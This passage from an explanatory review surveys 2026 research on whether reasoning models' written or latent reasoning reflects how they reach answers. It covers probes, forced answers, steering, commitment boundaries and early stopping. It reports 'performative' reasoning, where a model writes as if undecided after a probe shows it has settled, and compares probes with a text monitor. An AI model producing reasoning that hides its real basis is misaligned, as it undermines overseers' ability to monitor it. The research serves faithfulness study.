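The start marker shows the reverse pattern. Swapping its state changes nearly every answer, yet the marker alone supports only 4.9% accuracy. The swap has this effect because all six latent steps build on that state, while the answer position takes little from it directly. Blocking every latent position and both markers at once reduced accuracy to 3.8%, so this model needs its latent phase, even though it can do without most steps individually.

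This model never forms its final answer in the latent steps, although it could not answer without them. When Liang and Pan corrupted $x_3$, restoring the latent states from a clean run recovered none of the lost accuracy, while restoring the state at the answer position after the second layer recovered all of it. The model sends $x_3$ straight to the answer position and combines it there with the intermediate result.

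With three multiplications, both intermediate results usually became readable. With four or more, only the last one or two did, even on chains of 31 multiplications when the model had up to 20 latent steps. Liang and Pan explain this by the information that multiplications discard. For example, multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder mod 50 leaves only five possible results, whatever the previous number was. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and discard information in this way. The chance that four inputs in a row discard nothing is $(20/49)^4$, or about 3%, so the model can often find the answer without following the early part of the chain.

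With a prime number such as 41 in place of 50, no multiplication discards information. Accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable in the latent steps. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in another task, built from lookup tables, where they could directly set how much information each step preserved. These are tiny models on artificial tasks, but the results are a reason not to assume that six latent steps correspond to six steps of reasoning.

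### Influence between steps

Li and colleagues also measured how a change at one latent step affects what one can read at later ones. They zeroed step $t$, stopped at a later step $s$ and compared the model's predictions with those of a normal run stopped at the same place:

$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(s)} \,\big\|\, \tilde{p}^{(s)}_{t}\big)\Big]$$

Here $p^{(s)}$ is the model's distribution over next tokens when it stops at step $s$, and $\tilde{p}^{(s)}_{t}$ is the same distribution after zeroing step $t$. They fed in the correct answer token by token (*teacher forcing*), which keeps the text the same in both runs, so differences in wording can't affect the comparison. They then averaged over the answer's tokens and all questions.

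The comparison models were ordinary models trained to write out their reasoning, which was divided into at most six segments. In these models, most of the influence ran from each segment to the next. Neighbouring segments accounted for at least 60% of it on GSM8K, where equal influence between all 15 pairs would give 33%. The share was much lower in the latent models, where early steps often had their strongest effect several steps later, and in Coconut often at the last step.

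Li and colleagues interpret this as influence that bypasses the steps in between, but their measurement doesn't quite establish that, because it captures the total effect of a change. Zeroing step 1 also alters steps 2 to 5. The change could pass through each of them in turn while having little effect on any answer the model gives before step 6, which would look like a jump from step 1 to step 6. Showing a bypass would require holding steps 2 to 5 at their original values while zeroing step 1, and checking whether the effect remained.

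In the latent models, much more of the influence also went to the last two steps, though equal influence across all pairs would already give 60%, since 9 of the 15 pairs end at step 5 or 6. The comparison with written reasoning is still informative, but it isn't entirely like for like, because a written segment has many tokens and Li and colleagues changed the state only at the last one.

### Two readouts that disagree about undecided questions

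A model might settle on an answer at its first latent step or keep alternatives open until the end. Li and colleagues looked into this with StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal. They sampled several answers to each question and kept the questions on which the model sometimes said yes and sometimes no. At each latent step they then estimated the probabilities of the two answers and took the smaller one:

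$$\mathrm{SS}(t) = \min\big(p_{\text{yes}}(t),\, p_{\text{no}}(t)\big)$$

This *superposition score* is 0.5 when both answers are equally likely and close to zero when one dominates.

Li and colleagues used two readouts. The first scored "yes" and "no" by teacher forcing in a fixed answer sentence, and its superposition score was low from the first step onwards. The second, a probe on the latent state, gave a much higher score that dropped clearly only at the last step. They conclude that the output leans towards one answer early, while the latent states keep information about the alternative until late.

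Each readout's result could also have a less interesting explanation. If the answer sentence made "yes" 95% likely on every question, the superposition score would be 0.05 at every step, whatever the model went on to answer. The score doesn't depend on which answer is more likely, so it can't reveal this bias. A probe that can't read the state at all will assign about 50% to each answer, the same result as for a state that supports both. The paper describes the probe both as a fixed prompt that turns the state into token probabilities and as a trained linear classifier, and these could fail differently.

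Models that reason in latent vectors usually compute them from the question without sampling, so randomness enters only when the model writes tokens. Every run on a question would then pass through the same latent states, and no readout of those states could predict which answer a particular run will give. Reporting how often each readout's top answer matches the model's most frequent answer at each step would help show whether a readout misses a run's answer because the model's answers vary between runs or because the readout is uninformative.

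## What does an early readable answer show about written reasoning?

Written reasoning is easier to experiment on than latent steps, because a researcher can cut, edit or replace the text without directly changing a hidden state. If a readout recovers the answer when the model has written only a tenth of its reasoning, the rest may not be needed to reach that answer. Several groups tested this possibility in 2026. Some concluded that much of the text comes after the model has already determined its answer, and others that the model computes its answer as it writes.

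### Forced answers and probes over a whole text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues used forced answering and also planted mistakes in the reasoning. They took the loss in performance as a rough measure of how much the answer depended on the written reasoning. Han and colleagues summarise the result by saying that this dependence varies with the task and the size of the model.

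Boppana and colleagues end each partial text with a prompt that asks for one of four options, then convert the logits of the letters A to D into probabilities. They can do this at any point in the reasoning to plot how the answer develops. If a forced answer matches the final one, the text so far was enough to produce that answer with that prompt. But the model may work out the answer only after the cut, as it may when latent steps are cut short.

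A probe adds no passes through the model, but it has to find the relevant states in a text that may run to thousands of tokens. Boppana and colleagues first tried linear probes on the state of a single token, and these did little better than chance at every layer and position. They suggest that no single token reliably carries the current answer, because the model updates it only at certain points. Their *attention probe* instead learns which tokens to look at. In outline, it computes

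$$a_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_j}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{q\cdot h_k}}, \qquad c_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_j h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ at one layer, $q$ is a vector that the probe learns, and $c_i$ is a weighted average of all the states up to token $i$. A classifier turns $c_i$ into probabilities for the four options. Boppana and colleagues trained one such probe for each layer, on responses cut at random points, and report the best layer, which favours the probe slightly.

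Because the probe uses every token so far, it can also pick up an answer that the text has already named. The comparison is with the text monitor, the second language model, which is given only the words. Boppana and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor and let it reply that no answer was apparent yet, to discourage it from solving the question itself.

### Recall questions and graduate-level questions

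On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the text monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and mostly improved together. Boppana and colleagues quantify this contrast by dividing each response into steps of 5%, fitting a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, and averaging the difference between the slopes of the two curves.

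| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.85 to 0.95 over a response, while the monitor's rises from 0.25 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.70, so the measure is 0.60. If the probe rises from 0.50 to 0.90 and the monitor from 0.30 to 0.70, the measure is zero, although the probe is 20 points ahead throughout. A value near zero therefore means the two improve at about the same rate, and the text may still leave out something the probe can read.

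The difference between MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond is very large for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS, the value on GPQA-Diamond is still about half that on MMLU-Redux, so it's less clear that this model's text keeps pace with its internal state on hard questions.

Difficulty also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues tested smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the answer to an MMLU question could at first be read with accuracy little better than chance, and accuracy rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A smaller model may need to reason through a question that R1 answers from memory.

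Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were undecided. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe gave one option more than 90% probability throughout. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe first favoured the correct answer for Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

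They also looked for backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations in the text. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. These responses contained 0.020 such moments per step (one in 50 steps), compared with 0.045 (one in 22) in the others. That is a weaker contrast than the paper's abstract suggests when it says that the moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence. They also found no consistent order between the moments and the shifts. In R1's MMLU responses, reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's confidence, while in GPT-OSS they tended to come before it.

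### Answers readable before the reasoning begins

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) read a model's answer at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. They gave five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models four sets of yes-or-no questions. In one set, each question is whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone.

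Their probe is the difference between two averages,

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ is the average state over the prompts that the model went on to answer with yes, and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ is the same for no. They score a new prompt by how closely its state points in the direction of $w$. A single token is enough here, perhaps because it is always the same token in the prompt and the answers have stable meanings. When Cox and colleagues applied the unembedding to the anachronism direction, they found words such as "impossible" near the top.

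They then tested whether the models needed their reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 questions the model had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In a separate test, another model edited the reasoning slightly so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models. The probe score is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5.

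| Task | Probe score before reasoning | Answers changed without reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social norms | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms, the probe predicts the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning begins, and the models usually give the same answer without the reasoning. Yet misleading reasoning changes most of their answers. A model guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would change about half its answers, so the three of five models that changed 70% or more were following the false reasoning. Cox and colleagues say the models hold the early answer "defeasibly", meaning until something overrides it.

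The logical deduction results suggest that an answer can be hard to read early even when the model doesn't need written reasoning to reach it. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the probe scored only 0.690, but removing the reasoning changed none of the 50 answers. The model could apparently work out those answers after the token where the probe was applied, without written steps. This doesn't mean that reasoning is useless on the task, because the 50 questions were ones the model had got right, and the prompt still contained four worked examples with reasoning. In a separate comparison that also removed the reasoning from the examples, the same model's accuracy was 72.4%, compared with 83.2% with reasoning.

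To test whether the models use the direction $w$, Cox and colleagues *steered* them by adding a multiple of $w$ to the state at one layer for every token after the prompt. Steering often turned a correct answer into the opposite one, and more often than adding a random direction of the same length did. In one case, a model that had answered a question about Lionel Messi correctly wrote, when steered, that he was a basketball player and drew the conclusion that followed from that. In other cases, the stated facts stayed correct but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

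Cox and colleagues take the second kind of case as evidence that the answer can bypass the written reasoning. But they also steered the tokens of the final answer, so they may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no" at the end. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer. Much of the steered text was also confused. Another model classified 108 of 200 sampled responses as containing both a false statement and a conclusion that didn't follow.

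The method did not carry over to GPT-OSS 20B, the only model Cox and colleagues tested that was trained to reason at length. A probe could read the model's answer in advance on anachronisms, scoring above 0.9, but did much worse on the other tasks. Steering had no clear effect on any task, even anachronisms. Cox and colleagues speculate that such models rely more on what they have written, but the result would look the same if steering had failed for some other reason.

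### The sentence after which the answer stays the same

MMLU questions and simple yes-or-no tasks might be special because a model can often answer them at once. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at problems where reasoning helps. They used mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond, with three open models: GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. They forced an answer after every sentence of the reasoning and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ after sentence $i$, measured on the first token of the answer. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest rise:

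$$i^* = \underset{1\le i\le n}{\arg\max}\;(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

For example, if the confidence goes from 0.10 without any reasoning to 0.15, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.90 over four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence. But the formula also returns a boundary when the confidence rises steadily. If the values are 0.10, 0.25, 0.41, 0.56 and 0.71, the boundary is the second sentence, because its rise is 0.01 larger than the others.

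Scalena and colleagues therefore checked whether the rise in confidence was abrupt. Across 3,119 of GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning texts, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, and most confidence values were close to either the starting or the final level. This is good evidence that one sentence usually makes most of the difference to that model's answer, at least when the answer is forced.

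The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma's texts and after 43% to 68% in those of GPT-OSS 20B. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task. The large difference between easy and hard questions in R1 may not contradict this, because the two studies kept different responses. Scalena and colleagues dropped every text where the model could answer correctly without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. That filter would have removed most of R1's confident answers to recall questions. The texts that remain are also more likely to contain a large single rise in confidence, because the filter requires a large overall rise.

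A researcher can identify the boundary only once the text is complete. Before the boundary, the models often gave a confident forced answer that they later abandoned. In GPT-OSS 20B's answers to 500 mathematics problems, these guesses had an average probability of 0.69, and texts that contained them were more than twice as long as texts that went straight to the final answer. Someone who forces a confident answer halfway through therefore can't tell from that answer alone whether the model will keep it.

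### Changing the numbers before and after the boundary

After the boundary, the forced answer changes little. Scalena and colleagues call the remaining text *epiphenomenal*, a term from philosophy for something that accompanies a process without affecting it. To test this, they altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They chose a share of the numbers at random, raised or lowered each by up to 5, and forced a new answer. The table shows how often the new answer matched the original.

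| Share of numbers altered | Text up to the boundary only, with numbers altered there | Whole text, with numbers altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues take the difference between the columns as evidence that the reasoning up to the boundary matters and the rest has "little to no influence". The left column does show that the model relies on the numbers in the prefix. When the researchers altered none of those numbers, the model always gave its original answer from the prefix.

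The comparison between the columns is less informative, because the two tests differ in more than where the text is altered. The model gets only damaged text in the left column, but in the right column it gets an undamaged prefix, already known to be sufficient, before the damaged text. We would expect it to do better with the intact prefix even if it gave every sentence equal weight. A fairer comparison would keep the whole text in both tests and alter the same number of figures, before the boundary in one test and after it in the other.

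The right column also shows that the later text can influence the answer. Altering half the numbers after the boundary changed the answer in 28% of cases, even though the prefix still contained the complete solution.

Suppose a model writes "12 × 7 = 84, so the answer is 84. Check: 84 / 7 = 12. The answer is 84." If a researcher removes everything after the first sentence, the model still answers 84. If the researcher instead changes the last number to 86, the text contains two conflicting results, and the model may copy the second. As with the two copies in the adding model, removing one copy can leave the answer unchanged even when editing that copy would change the answer.

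Truncation therefore shows that the text up to the boundary is enough to produce the answer. It does not show whether the model uses the remaining text in a normal run, and the altered numbers suggest that it sometimes does. Scalena and colleagues warn against reading "epiphenomenal" as "useless". Their method detects only changes in the top forced answer, so the later text might still adjust the model's confidence or help with a follow-up question. They also note that the prompt pushes the model to commit to an answer it might otherwise have kept considering.

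### The final answer or the next word

When a model compares candidate answers in writing, it has to name them, and just before it writes a name, its hidden state must contain enough information to produce that name. A probe that recovers the answer at that point may be detecting the next word, even if the model has not settled on an answer. Han and colleagues tested this by training two probes of the same design at the same tokens, one to predict the candidate the model will name next and the other to predict its final answer.

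Their main task is a synthetic puzzle with several candidates, all in the same role so that the surface wording doesn't reveal the answer. They applied the probes at the token just before the model first names a wrong candidate, and kept only texts where it had not yet named the right one. In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe identified the next candidate 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance. The second identified the final answer 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. Results were similar in Llama 3.1 8B, at 86.7% for the next candidate and 24.0% for the final answer.

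The final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, the probe was right 18.2% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. A researcher who saw only the 85.7% might mistake it for a sign that the model was deciding on its answer.

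Han and colleagues trained the two probes separately, so the experiment shows which of the two signals is stronger at these tokens, not that a final-answer probe named the wrong candidate by mistake. The puzzle takes several steps, so the model may also not have worked out the answer by then. To check that the probe could detect an answer, they planted one in the model's states. When the planted answer was at a tenth of full strength, the probe recovered it 31.7% of the time. It would therefore probably have detected a signal of that strength and form, but it might have missed one that was weaker or stored differently.

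On MMLU questions, the order reversed. Han and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode and used an attention probe over the whole text so far. They looked only at tokens where the next option letter to appear differed from the final answer. The probe read the final answer 62.8 percentage points above its baseline, and the next letter only 23.0 points above its own.

The final answer was still 40.2 points above its baseline at tokens before the text had mentioned any option letter. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. These results support the claim that some multiple-choice answers are readable early, and make it unlikely that the probe was only reading the next letter or solving the questions itself.

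The two experiments differed in model, task, choice of tokens and type of probe, so we can't tell from them what reversed the order. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by running two models on both tasks with the same method. But on the puzzle, the probes for the next candidate failed to train properly. The researchers left those results out, reasoning that a probe that doesn't train provides no evidence about what the states contain.

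They also tried two interventions. First, they steered the states in the direction that made the probe favour a different candidate. To check the method, they steered at the point where the model writes its final answer, which should have changed the answer. It changed none of 400, so they draw no conclusion from the steering. In the second, exploratory intervention, they replaced the state just before the model names one candidate with the state just before it names another in the same text.

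The swap changed the next name to the other candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. This is close to what one would expect, because the whole state just before a word contains what the later layers need to write it. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap, which suggests that a state can control which candidate the model mentions without controlling which one it chooses. Han and colleagues don't claim that the answer is insensitive to the swap, because they had not decided in advance how large an effect would count as sensitivity.

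### Answers that form as the model writes

When a task requires intermediate results that a model can't easily keep track of without writing them down, the evidence suggests that the written reasoning contributes to the answer. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used small systems of equations such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, with A as the unknown. The model first writes B = 5 and then A = 6. They trained a separate linear probe for every variable, layer and token position, and made sure that no expression in the test problems had appeared in training, so that the probes couldn't memorise sums.

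On problems like this one, they tested nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Before the reasoning began, the best probe's accuracy for A was 17.8% to 26.0%, depending on the model. During the reasoning, it reached at least 93.2% in every model and 100% in eight of them. The value of B was partly readable in advance, with 28.9% to 67.4% accuracy, so the models may have started on the first step while reading the problem. A variable that the answer didn't depend on never became reliably readable.

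The probe for A passed 90% accuracy only in the last equation, where the model writes the value. Han and colleagues warn that a probe at such a point may be detecting the next word, so the high accuracy there can't show when the model computed the value. The probe's low accuracy earlier in the text is more informative, though a linear probe can miss a value that the model stores in another form.

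Kudo and colleagues therefore also intervened by copying hidden states from a run on one problem into a run on another, one equation and a few layers at a time. Copying states from the written reasoning could change the final answer, with the later parts having the most effect, but copying states from the problem statement after the reasoning was complete could not. This is good evidence that the final answer depends on the written steps. It doesn't show how far the model had planned those steps beforehand, because the text was already in place when they altered the problem's states, and they explicitly set that question aside.

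Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, used one method to compare twelve tasks. For each layer, they trained a small network to predict the final answer from a single hidden state. In one task, Parity, the model must determine whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, and it counts through the digits in writing. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these tasks, the predicted probability of the right answer was about 0.51 after the second-to-last digit and 0.97 after the last one.

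Parity is a strict test of whether a model has counted ahead. If the last digit is as likely to change the result as not, even a perfect record of the count so far predicts the answer correctly only half the time. A running count, like the stored digit $s$ in the adding model, can therefore be needed for the answer without helping to predict it, so the readings near 0.5 don't show that the earlier steps did nothing useful.

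On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, Xu and colleagues found an early signal of the answer, but in Qwen3-32B this signal was less accurate than the answers the model gave without any reasoning. They conclude that the signal reflects a rough impression of the answer rather than a plan worked out in advance. The comparison favours the direct answers, because they come from a full run of the model, while the readout uses only one state from the beginning of the text. The result still counts against the idea that the model completes its reasoning internally before it starts to write.

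Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in their tasks. The answer tends to be readable at the start when the model can recall or recognise it immediately, and only near the end when the model has to combine several results. An exam question also has four options, and a vague association may favour one of them before any calculation, a shortcut that isn't available for a sum.

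### Stopping the reasoning early

Boppana and colleagues used a probe to decide when to stop the model's reasoning. This requires the probe to be calibrated, so that, for example, its answers are right about 95% of the time when its confidence is 95%. Their probe was close to calibrated on MMLU-Redux and, without much further training, on GPQA-Diamond.

The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, but its section on early stopping reports different figures. Stopping R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% and also kept 97%. With the same share of accuracy kept, the savings on the two exams differ less than the abstract suggests. The output in these tests was the probe's own prediction, so a successful early exit shows that the partial run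 and a trained classifier were together enough to produce the answer.

Scalena and colleagues trained an attention probe to recognise when the model has reached its final answer. Once the probe detects this for $k$ sentences in a row, the method stops the reasoning and the model gives a forced answer. The method also works for problems without a fixed list of options. On mathematics problems like those in the probe's training data, GPT-OSS 20B kept 89% of its accuracy with $k=1$ and used 39% fewer tokens. With $k=5$, it kept 98% and used 26% fewer. The probe worked better than cutting every text at the same percentage of its length, which ignores how much the point where the model reaches its final answer varies between problems.

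The method worked less well on the logic puzzles, which were not in the probe's training data, saving only 6% of the tokens and lowering accuracy from 97% to 86%. On the mathematics problems, the largest saving was 55%, for Gemma, but in that test the probe also stopped before the boundary in 16% of the texts. Scalena and colleagues advise caution where a single wrong answer would have serious consequences, as in medicine or law.

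Xu and colleagues use their readout to skip the reasoning almost entirely. They let the model write five tokens and measure how spread out the predicted answer probabilities are:

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $C$ is the number of possible answers, 20 in their setup. The value is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when all are equally likely. If the value is below 0.1, they switch off the reasoning mode and have the model answer directly. A split of 92% to 8% between two options scores about 0.09, so the rule requires high confidence. Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and none of the Parity problems. Across all the tasks, it skipped only 2.8%, and average accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points.
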